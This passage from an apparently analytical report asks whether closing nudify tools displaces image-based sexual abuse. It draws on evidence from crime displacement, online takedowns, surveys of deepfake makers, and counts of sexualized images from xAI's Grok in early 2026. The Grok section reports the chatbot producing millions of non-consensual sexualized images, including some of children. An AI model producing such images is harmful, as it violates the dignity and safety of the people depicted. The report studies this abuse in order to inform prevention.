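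Image abuse could fit either pattern. A man who makes a fake in anger after an argument may have lost interest by the next day, but one who has wanted pictures of a particular colleague for months has a motive more like the thief's. The Bogotá results are therefore a reason to expect displacement to vary between users, and they don't provide a single rate for all of them.

### When offenders change their method

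The evidence on changes of method is thin, but it includes one clear case of displacement. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied gates that closed off the alleys behind houses, which burglars had used to reach back doors and windows. After the gates went up, a larger share of burglaries in the area began at the front of the house or another entry point, but the total number fell substantially. Some burglars had adapted, but their burglaries only partly offset those the gates prevented.

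The adaptation did not appear at once, so an evaluation that ended soon after the gates were installed would have recorded only the fall.

CREST describes other adaptations. Two studies of burglary prevention, including security upgrades to doors, found that burglars changed tactics. Pirates also changed tactics when ships and ports became better guarded. Under a scheme that marked household property so that police could identify it if stolen, residential burglary fell but commercial burglary rose. After security tightened at the port of Rotterdam, port employees began helping cocaine smugglers get past the checks.

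Some offenders had no workable alternative. New identification rules greatly reduced check fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no displacement to a range of other crimes that the fraudsters might have taken up. After New York City and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell without an increase in bank robberies or other robberies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes such results to offenders' skills and knowledge. Someone who can pass a bad check may not know how to rob a bank or be willing to do it.

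A nudify tool and its substitute are usually much more alike than check fraud and bank robbery. The alley gates are a better comparison because the burglars still wanted the same things from the same houses and only needed another way in. Even there, most of the reduction in burglary remained after counting displacement. But entering from the front was riskier because it exposed burglars more to neighbors and passers-by, whereas switching to another nudify website may not add any risk.

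### What these studies could have missed

Small counts make displacement hard to measure even in the simple example at the start of this section, where burglaries in the nearby area rose from 80 to 90. If burglaries occur independently, the difference between two counts of that size typically varies by about 13 through chance alone, so the usual 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 16 to a rise of 36. The patrols prevented 40 burglaries in the treated area, so the data are compatible with anything from substantial diffusion to displacement that canceled 90% of the gain. With ten times as many burglaries in every area, the range for displacement would narrow to between 5% and 45% of the gain. Real crimes often cluster, which makes the uncertainty larger.

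Many policing studies would struggle to detect displaced crime. According to Blattman and colleagues, the median hot spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked for displaced crime only within one or two blocks. They argue that even when the earlier studies are taken together, the margin of error is wide enough to include large harmful spillovers. A finding of "no significant displacement" in such a study means that the researchers could not detect any, but some may still have occurred.

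Searching a wider area doesn't solve the problem, because a few dozen displaced offenses can't be distinguished from the normal variation that Pease described. The Bogotá researchers could search more widely because they had so many streets, but they still could not estimate the citywide effect precisely.

Another weakness is that most evaluators compare one period before a measure with one period after it, which hides changes within each period. If crime fell everywhere for two months and then moved next door, the average might show no displacement. The delayed response to the alley gates suggests that this can happen. How long researchers need to wait depends on how long the alternative takes to learn. They might see users move from one website to another within a few days, but people could take months to learn to run their own models.

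Some displaced crime never appears in the data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose figures the researcher cannot get, or turn to offenses that victims seldom report. It gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is harder to detect. Making abusive images in private is also harder to detect.

### Is there such a thing as distance between websites?

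The strongest results in this literature are about place, and distance explains much of them. Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders become less likely to take an opportunity the further it is from places they know, which he called familiarity decay. Travel takes time, and offenders know less about the risks on an unfamiliar street. Crime also concentrates in a small number of places that suit it. A drug dealer who loses a busy corner near a main road may find no other corner within reach with as many customers.

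Two of the explanations for why street crime did not move elsewhere largely disappear online. The dealers in Jersey City feared the people who controlled other corners, but the operators of nudify websites want new customers. For some of the women in London, the obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth the journey, whereas switching to another website takes almost no effort.

Familiarity still matters with image tools. A user may know of only one service, or may not trust an unknown site with his card details. But the difficulty of switching tools varies more from user to user than walking distance in a city does. Someone who already knows how to run a model may find that easier than switching to a website that charges him. Switching can also become easier overnight when somebody publishes a simpler tool.

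Choosing a control is also harder online. In a study of street crime, offenders may move into the control area and distort the comparison. Suppose a measure cuts offenses on a treated street from 100 to 60, but 10 of the blocked offenses move to a control street, where offenses rise from 100 to 110. A researcher who takes that rise as the general trend would credit the measure with preventing 50 offenses, when the net reduction is 30. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder*, an evaluation of safety staff posted at intersections in San Francisco, addresses this risk by repeating the analysis without the adjacent intersections.

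When a nudify website closes, its customers are most likely to move to its competitors. This makes the competitors a poor control group, even though they are the services most similar to the closed site. A researcher who used them as the control would mistake the displaced customers for general growth in demand, so the closure would seem more effective the more customers it displaced.

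## What happened when other online services were closed or blocked?

Displaced activity is easier to trace online than on the street because online services leave records. Researchers have tracked where activity went by counting visits to seized websites, payments to illegal markets and searches for blocked services. In most of these cases, users could find a substitute with a single search. Some markets recovered within days, but a few measures still had a visible effect months later.

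### Attack services that came back within days

Booters are websites that knock other people's computers offline for a fee, using distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood the target with more traffic than it can handle. They have a lot in common with nudify websites. Customers need almost no skill, and a month of unlimited attacks costs about $20. Many customers are thought to be teenagers, some of them trying to beat an opponent in a game. Small booters buy capacity from larger ones, and operators describe the service as a way to test a network.

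American, British and Dutch police seized dozens of booters' web addresses in December 2022, and a smaller set followed in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police prepare the operation.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
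| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40%, for up to six weeks | None detectable |

The second wave looks like a failure, probably because nine of its 11 booters had already come back once. The operators who gave up easily had quit in December, so the police were now dealing with those most likely to return.

Seized sites that came back online did not regain most of their traffic. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and their replacements settled at about 5,000, although most had nearly the same name. Vu and colleagues report a loss of 80–90%, while these rounded counts imply 75–80%.

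The number of attacks fell after the takedown but then recovered. On one network of decoy computers, which attackers mistake for machines they can exploit, attacks fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000. Three other data sources also showed a fall, but it lasted about six weeks at most. These figures may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the four sources had shown a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable takedown.

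Vu and colleagues found that the two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves but did not absorb the seized booters' share of the market. Small new booters drove the recovery. Anyone who tracked only the seized names would have recorded a large and lasting fall, even though attacks were back to normal within weeks. It would be easy to make the same mistake by tracking only a single nudify brand.

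Many users already knew of other sites. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that tried to reach a seized site tried to reach more than one.

### Cutting off advertising and payments

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied earlier actions. They predicted the number of attacks each week from the trend and the season, then looked for periods when the real count fell well below the prediction. Five such periods matched known events.

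The longest drop in denial-of-service attacks began in October 2016, when HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters, which carry out these attacks for a fee, advertised. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators, and attacks fell by 32% for 10 weeks. After police took down Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks.

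The longest fall therefore followed a measure that made booters harder to find but did not remove any. The comparison is rough, because police had arrested the operators of a leading booter only weeks before HackForums acted, and researchers who start from a dip and then look for its cause may credit the wrong event.

The two main measures of attacks also diverged after the 2018 operation. The decoy computers recorded a flat trend, but the booters' own published counts began to climb again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe booters had switched to a type of attack the decoys could not record. This would be displacement by method, and a researcher with only the decoy data would have missed it.

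Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reach customers before they bought anything. From December 2017 to June 2018 it paid for Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but its apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

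Booters also lost customers because of payment restrictions. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the customers who had paid one large booter through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have kept launching attacks through a competitor that took an easier form of payment.

Police were still seizing booters' web addresses in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The researchers who evaluated the 2022 operation do not expect the market to be eliminated. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), a blog post about their study, argues that it would be a win if booters stopped being an easy tool for teenagers and gamers and survived only as niche services for committed criminals.

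### Drug markets

Dark-web markets are shopping sites that people reach through anonymizing software. Silk Road, the first large one for drugs, was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day in 2013, before American authorities shut it down that October. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated sales by treating each customer review as one purchase. They believe two competitors soon made up for the lost sales. By late January 2014, total sales were far above their level before the closure. Police closed several more markets at once in November 2014, and within weeks total sales were back to more than half their previous level.

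*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in a longer series of 24 market closures, using data on 133 million Bitcoin transactions. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Only nine of the closures were police raids. In 12 others the operators took their customers' money, and in the remaining three they closed voluntarily.

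Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of the number the researchers would have expected without the closure. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market. It was usually the one with the most trade, so they didn't need to search widely for a substitute.

The people who moved had traded more than those who stopped, with a median of $3,883 compared with $387. That tenfold gap is partly due to counting trade outside the closed market, since people who carried on elsewhere would naturally have more of it. On the closed market alone, the medians were $263 and $74, a ratio of about 3.5. Closures still stopped a larger share of people than of trade, as in the invented example of a thousand image users. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) traces the resilience of these markets mostly to buyers, not sellers,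 which would help explain why removing sellers and operators has so little effect.

Police tried to damage trust directly in 2017. In early July the FBI took down AlphaBay, then a leading market, without announcing it. Many users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, collected personal information such as street addresses, then shut it down and told the public what they had done.

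van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined 220 sellers who registered on Dream Market, the new market leader, that July and August. Half had sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, and only 2% had sold on Hansa but not AlphaBay. Another 40% had no traceable history. Among the 131 with a known past, about a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both. Sellers build their reputations on these identifiers, so they do not change them lightly, and some of the "new" sellers may have been old ones who had given up their identities altogether.

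But Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market in any case. The study also measured how cautious sellers became, not how much they sold. Dream Market's membership nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2017.

When an online market closes, its sellers do not always move to the obvious successor. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, followed 83 Swedish sellers after Flugsvamp 3.0, a market that served Sweden, closed. The sellers rejected its successor, Flugsvamp 4. Moving is harder for sellers whose customers are all in one country, since a large international market may have few buyers there.

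Closures can also publicize the activity they are meant to suppress. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* cites critics who argue that police operations give drug markets free publicity. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite research linking news coverage of the Silk Road closures to higher sales.

### Sex advertisements

In March 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, which removed legal protection from websites that knowingly support sex trafficking. Craigslist took down its personal advertisements two days later. On April 6 the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, after a money-laundering indictment. Both sites had carried advertisements for consensual sex work as well as for trafficked people.

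*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 American cities that all lost the same two advertising sites. Some cities had relied on the two sites much more than others. Other sites grew most in the cities that lost the most advertisements, as expected if the closures pushed advertisements elsewhere. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from the closed sites had led to 0.73 new ones on other sites.

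For every 100 advertisements removed, the net reduction was about 27. Displacement averaged only 0.41 new advertisements for each one lost over the whole period after the closures, because it started lower and grew. An evaluation that ended after a month or two would have shown a much larger net reduction.

More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States, and several of the surviving sites moved their registration abroad around the time of the closures. Google searches for alternatives jumped, and the surviving sites were easy to find because nearly all of them appeared in the first 20 results. They also looked and worked much like the closed ones.

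Zeng and colleagues found no detectable effect on reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes. Supporters of the law had hoped it would reduce trafficking, and opponents had feared more violence against sex workers who could no longer screen clients online. The data support neither prediction, but they are crude, since the figures for killings and rapes cover all cases, including those unrelated to sex work.

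### Blocking one pirate site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and television. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) compared orders of different sizes. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, people switched to other pirate sites and to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and did not use legal services more. Later orders blocked many sites at once, 19 in one case, and were more effective at moving people to legal services. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra time it took to find an unblocked site and learn to use it.

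This supports closing similar services together, but the comparison with image abuse is limited. People who give up piracy can watch the same films through a legal subscription, while someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no legal substitute and so has more reason to keep looking.

### Banned communities

Reddit banned several abusive forums in 2015, including one for mocking fat people and another for racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analyzed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the forums' members did next. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed on Reddit reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they joined did not become noticeably more hateful.

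That is a large fall without displacement inside Reddit, but the study did not measure what departing members wrote on other websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two other communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization.

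After Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, the dedicated site MrDeepFakes appeared. A community that shrinks after a ban may also grow back. Vu and colleagues mention an online harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to force it offline in late 2022.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since 2023, many American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. These laws provide a natural test of displacement because some large sites complied, often by blocking all visitors from the state, while others did not.

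Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws to a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of states without such laws, used to estimate what would have happened if the law had not passed. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, searches for the largest non-complying site were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%.

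The rise and the first fall are percentages of different starting amounts, so their similar size does not mean they cancel out. If the complying site began with 100 searches and the other with 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 29. Search counts also miss visits by regular users who type an address from memory, and Google's figures do not separate adults from the children the laws are meant to protect. The figures still show that a rule only some sites obey sends part of the audience to the sites that ignore it.

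### Searches for child abuse material

In 2013 Google and Microsoft began blocking results and showing warnings when people searched for child sexual abuse material. Steel (2015), in *Web-Based Child Pornography*, found that such searches fell by 67% within about a year. The Russian search engine Yandex did not take similar steps and had no comparable fall, so a general loss of interest is unlikely to explain the drop.

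Yandex is an imperfect control, however, because some of Google's users may have moved there. Others may have turned to file-sharing networks or private groups, which search data do not cover. Still, the fall of two-thirds suggests that many of these searches came from people who would not go to much trouble.

Randomized trials give better evidence that a warning itself can change behavior. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard and colleagues (2022) set up a fake website that claimed to offer legal pornography of young-looking adults. They randomly assigned 419 young men who tried to enter the site to see one of several warnings or none. Men who saw a warning were significantly less likely to continue. In a related trial, the same research group offered free pornography to men who would upload sexual images of women,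 and warnings again reduced the number who proceeded.

The second trial comes closest to image abuse because it tested willingness to expose somebody else. But neither trial could track what the men who turned back did next. Some may have given up the idea, and others may have gone straight to another site, perhaps because they suspected a trap.

A larger test ran on the British version of Pornhub from 2022 to 2023. Users who searched for child abuse material saw a warning and a chatbot that offered help to stop. Scanlan and colleagues (2024) found that such searches declined during the trial, and that most users who triggered a warning made no further search of that kind in the same session. Although the trial covered only one website, this result is stronger evidence of discouragement than a single refused click, because these users could easily have tried again with other words.

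### What separates lasting falls from quick recoveries

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Measure | Easiest substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing one drug market | The largest competing market | Total trade recovered in nine days on average |
| Closing two sites for sex advertisements | Foreign sites in ordinary search results | 73% of lost advertisements replaced by month seven |
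| Seizing 48 booters | Surviving and new booters | Attacks recovered within about six weeks |
| Closing the main forum section for booter advertising | Scattered chat channels | Attacks 30% lower for 13 weeks |
| Blocking one pirate site | Other pirate sites | No increase in legal viewing |
| Banning Reddit communities | Websites of their own | Smaller communities, one of them more toxic |
| Age checks that some sites ignored | Sites that ignored them | Searches shifted toward a non-complying site |
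| Blocking searches for child abuse material | Other search engines or private networks | Searches down 67% in about a year |

Activity generally recovered fastest where users could easily find a close substitute. Drug buyers already knew the next-largest market, and people looking for sex advertisements found similar sites on the first pages of Google. Activity stayed down longer when HackForums removed the place where customers looked for booters, and piracy blocks worked better when they covered many sites. These cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, and they were measured by different outcomes, from searches to money spent. But they are consistent with Cornish and Clarke's argument about physical crime.

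Loss of trust has a less certain effect. A theft from the market that replaced Silk Road cut that market's sales for months but did not hurt its competitors, so customers' distrust shifted trade between markets without clearly reducing it. The Hansa operation made sellers more careful, and booter users became more afraid of arrest, but neither study shows a lasting fall in total trade. Distrust can reduce total trade only if it spreads to the substitutes. That could happen with nudify tools, because a customer who uploads a colleague's photo and pays by card gives an unknown operator material for blackmail, but none of these cases tests this.

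The evidence that repeated takedowns work is weak. The second wave of takedowns against booters had no detectable effect on attacks, and dark-web trade grew from 2014 until late 2018 despite repeated closures. Measures that stayed in place did better. A search-engine block affects users every time they search, while a seizure interrupts them once and they can then move elsewhere. The British advertisements also fit this pattern, because attacks grew again after the agency stopped paying for them.

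How well a measure works may depend as much on the share of casual users as on the measure itself. Typing a search takes seconds, so search engines attract curious and impulsive people whom a warning can still deter. Dark-web markets have fewer such users. Regular customers have already installed special software, bought cryptocurrency and risked money on a stranger, so finding a new market is easy by comparison.

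## Who uses these tools, and how determined are they?

In the invented example, 600 of the thousand users gave up when a free tool closed. No survey appears to have measured the real share. But researchers have asked people whether they made sexual deepfakes, how they found the tool and why they did it, and the answers give some idea of how many would look for another tool.

### How many people admit it

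Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed teenagers and young adults in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Umbach later led another survey of adults in three countries, which Hedrih describes in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026).

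| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share who admitted it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ten countries, 2023 | 16,693 adults | Making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake sexual video since turning 18 | 1.8% (making: 1.0%) |
| United States, 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | Ever using technology to make deepfake nudes of someone else | 2% |
| Australia, Britain and the United States, published 2026 | 7,231 adults | Making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images without consent | 3.2% |

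The difference between 1.8% and 3.2% doesn't show that the abuse became more common, because the 2023 figure covers only video, while the newer survey also includes the still pictures that nudify tools typically make. The American rate was 2.6% in both, despite the wider definition. The British rate in the newer survey was 6.1%, more than twice the American one, although people in both countries can use the same websites. A gap that wide may partly reflect who joins survey panels.

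Men and younger adults were more likely to admit making deepfakes in the newer survey. In the ten-country survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women said they had made one. Thorn found that 2% of both young men and young women admitted it, but that result is based on only 24 people who said they had made one.

Many classmates can know about the same maker, so the share of teenagers who know one can be much higher than the share who make these images. According to Education Week (2025), 13% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey knew someone who had used AI to create or redistribute deepfake pornography of minors. Roughly 1% of those aged 13 to 17 told Thorn they had made such images themselves. If 1% is the true rate and makers are spread evenly, a teenager who would know if any of 14 others had made these images has a 13% chance of knowing a maker.

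Counts of victims vary even more. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 6% of teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and in Thorn's *Youth Perspectives Survey 2025*, 4% did. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports that more than a third said so in a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18. Even a reliable count of victims would not show how many people make these images, since one person can make images of many others.

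### Hidden offenses and false confessions

People who have made deepfake nudes have reasons to hide it. Thorn recruited respondents under 18 through a parent or guardian, who had to consent, so a 15-year-old might doubt that their answers would stay private. One percent of Thorn's respondents preferred not to say whether they had made a deepfake nude.

Careless or joking answers have the opposite effect, especially when the behavior is rare. Suppose 2% of respondents truthfully admit making a deepfake, and 1% of the other 98% tick the same box by mistake or as a joke. About a third of the people who ticked it would then never have made one. YouGov, which ran the ten-country survey, screened out bots and people who rushed through the questions, but such checks don't catch everyone.

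In the newer survey, people who shared deepfakes more often said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%), although women are the main targets in most other evidence. False answers might help explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Men also reported more victimization than women in the ten-country survey, and Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers may threaten men with images that never appear online. They add that many of the women in public deepfakes are actors and musicians, who may be less likely to take part in surveys.

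### Finding a tool and paying for it

Thorn asked its 24 makers how they had learned about the tools, and let them choose more than one answer. Social media was the most common answer, at 71%, followed by search engines at 53%. Another 25% said someone had sent them a direct link. About 70% had downloaded an app from an app store, and the rest had not needed to download anything. Because the sample is so small, the true share who used an app store could be from about half to 85%.

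The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that social media accounted for less than 4% of visits to the ten largest nudify websites. The two findings are compatible because a user may visit a website many times after discovering it. The makers Thorn studied also used apps and general photo editors, not just nudify websites.

Most of these young people took an easy route, but a determined user would also do that while it was open. Their choice therefore doesn't show whether they are casual or determined users, and the difference would become visible only after someone closed that route.

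Payment could help separate casual users from determined ones, but there is little evidence about how much makers spend. In the 2023 ten-country survey, 0.5% of adults said they had paid someone to make deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and 0.6% said they had made it themselves. ISD found that nudify sites typically offered one to five free images, then charged $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. Someone who wants to try the tool once can stop within the free allowance, so we can't tell whether they would have paid.

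### Why they did it

In the newer survey of adults, the most common reasons people gave for making sexual deepfakes were to experiment with the technology or show off. The most common reasons for sharing them were to have fun or make a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers did it for money. Current and former sexual partners were the most common targets.

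At least 66% of the makers therefore mentioned neither reputation nor money. Some of them may have had a lasting sexual interest in the person, so we can't assume they were all casual. People also say "It was a joke" to make an offense sound less serious.

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, 2025) reports on interviews with ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia, which show this kind of excuse in more detail. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* says the male perpetrators tended to play down the harm and to blame AI for making the images so easy to create. Opportunity theorists would agree that ease matters, but offenders also have a reason to believe this because it makes them seem less responsible. Some young men treated making and sharing the images as a way to bond or gain status. NZCity lists the other main motives in the interviews as money or sexual extortion,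 curiosity, and a wish for harm or revenge. The interviews show that these motives exist, but ten perpetrators are too few to show how common each one is.

The young makers in Thorn's survey gave a similar mix of reasons. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. An 18-year-old woman did it on a dare, and a 15-year-old boy said he was curious. An 18-year-old man said he was aroused and wasn't thinking straight.

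ISD analyzed 109,972 public posts from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026. Sexual gratification was one clear motive, and the target was often someone the user knew, such as a girlfriend, former partner, sister or cousin. Other users wanted to control, punish or publicly humiliate the person. One asked for images of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to leak a fake into a woman's group chat while she was in distress. Some requests to Grok were degrading without being sexual, such as one to put a woman in a niqab.

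ISD concludes that power and control are more fundamental to the abuse than sexual gratification. Its examples show that these motives exist, but not that they matter more. ISD searched 36,203 posts for three common insults to women and found 860 mentions, which is at most 2.4% of the posts. A user can degrade a woman without using those words, so the count is weak evidence for or against ISD's conclusion. A larger problem is that public posts overrepresent people who want an audience. In Thorn's small sample, 27% of makers said they had never shown the image to anyone, and a study of posts would miss them.

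### What a motive suggests about the next step

People make fake nudes for different reasons, and those reasons affect which substitutes would be similar enough, in Cornish and Clarke's sense, for them to switch to.

Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs a picture that other students will recognize and pass around, but it does not have to be convincing. If a chatbot refuses, they may use a crude face swap, an ordinary photo editor or a real intimate picture. In the newer survey of adults, 1.4% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share sexual images altered without AI, which shows that such methods remain in use. Another 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Restricting image tools could not have prevented those threats, because making them required no tool.

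People following a trend should be the easiest to stop, because they want to take part in what others are doing. If a chatbot stops undressing people in public replies, the shared joke ends, and a private image from a paid website would not replace it. People who are curious about what the technology can do should be just as easy to stop, though they may already have found out by the time the restriction arrives.

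Users with a sexual interest in a particular person are harder to predict. The desire can return after a failed attempt, but such a user may care more about realism than the bully does, so whether he accepts a substitute tool may depend on how good its images are. People who sell images have more reason to learn a difficult method because they have income to protect. Status can also be a reason to learn one. Users on 4chan call those who fill requests "wizards", and if easy tools disappeared, the people who could still make images might be admired even more.

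These are predictions from theory, and even a wish for revenge may pass, like the violent impulses in the Bogotá study. Many offenders also have several motives at once, and Parton and Rogers (2025) note in *The Predictors, Motivations, and Characteristics of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that such abuse rarely has a single cause. A boy might begin because of a dare and continue because he enjoys the attention, so his stated reason for making the first image would not predict what he does when the tool closes.

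### The missing question

None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show who stopped. They also provide little data on how many images each person makes, so it is unclear whether stopping most users would stop most of the abuse. Public records have the same limitation when they count events instead of people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, for example, identified 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced abusive images, but one user can start many conversations.

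No survey appears to have reported what makers did after losing a tool. Researchers could adapt the question Bennett and Wright asked burglars: "Think of the last time a tool you used to make a sexual image of someone refused, started charging or disappeared. What did you do in the following month?" The answers should include giving up, trying the same tool again, using another free service, paying, running a model at home, asking someone else, and harassing the person in another way. Researchers would also need to ask how many images the person made in the month before and the month after, and whether the images showed the same people.

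Surveys should ask users what they did after a website closed, rather than what they would do if their favorite one closed, because people can be badly wrong about their own future behavior. Thorn asked young people who had never been victims what they would do if someone made a deepfake nude of them, and 62% said they would tell a parent or another trusted family member. Only 34% of actual victims had done so, though the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

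Getting enough answers would be expensive. At the 3.2% rate in the newer survey, a sample of 10,000 adults would include about 320 people who had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. If a third of them had lost a tool, about 107 could answer the new question. If half of those said they had switched to another tool, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, even if everyone told the truth. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people again six months later, since some who said they had given up might have started again.

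## What happened when Grok made undressing people easy and was then restricted?

In January 2026 X restricted Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been making thousands of sexualized pictures of people an hour and posting them in public, so several groups were counting them before and after the restriction. Their counts are rare evidence of what happens when one way of making such pictures becomes available and is then partly restricted, but they are much less useful for finding out where the users went.

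### The sequence

Users can reach Grok in three ways, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law. They can tag the @Grok account in a public thread, where everyone can see its reply. They can also open a private chat inside X, or use Grok's own app and website. Other people see pictures made in the private chat, app or website only if the user shares them.

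| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account starts making images, and about a month later editing them |
| July 2025 | xAI brings in a model that better preserves the face in the original photo |
| December 23–24 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, which sends the user to Grok's website |
| December 28 | xAI learns that users are making sexual images without consent |
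| December 31 | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| January 9, 2026 | X limits the @Grok account's image tools to paying users |
| January 14 | X says the account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users |

Accounts differ slightly on two of these dates. The Scottish politics magazine Holyrood says the editing feature launched on December 29. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the paywall to January 8.

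Neither restriction covered the app or the website. After the paywall, the website was still making graphic sexual images for free, according to Futurism (2026).

### How many images Grok made

Three counts describe the surge. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analyzed 24 hours of the @Grok account's pictures on January 5 and 6. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 pictures from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

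| Count | Period | What it included | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized images of women, men and children | About 3.0 million | 11,400 |

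The hourly averages in the last two rows and Oh's daily total are calculated from the published figures. The three counts cover different dates and use different definitions, but they are close enough to make the scale believable.

CCDH multiplied the 65% share it found in a sample of 20,000 pictures by an estimated total of 4.6 million. Sampling error could change the result by only about 30,000 in either direction. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

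CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized pictures depends more on its definition than on sampling error. It counted a picture as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear or underwear, or coated in a fluid meant to look sexual, even if the person had agreed to it or did not exist. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reported that adult performers, some of them AI-generated, were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention, and that they made up a sizable part of the visible feed. The number of sexual deepfakes was therefore lower than 3 million, but nobody has measured how much lower.

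Oh also compared Grok with five other leading websites for such images. In Bloomberg's report, published in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), the five "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour", which could mean 79 combined or 79 each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined figure, which would put Grok's output at about 85 times theirs. If each site averaged 79, the five made 395 an hour and Grok made about 17 times as many.

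On either reading, the comparison is uneven because Grok's total includes "sexually suggestive" pictures, while the figure for the other sites covers undressing images. A count of new pictures on a website would also miss those that customers make and keep private.

### Did ease create the abuse?

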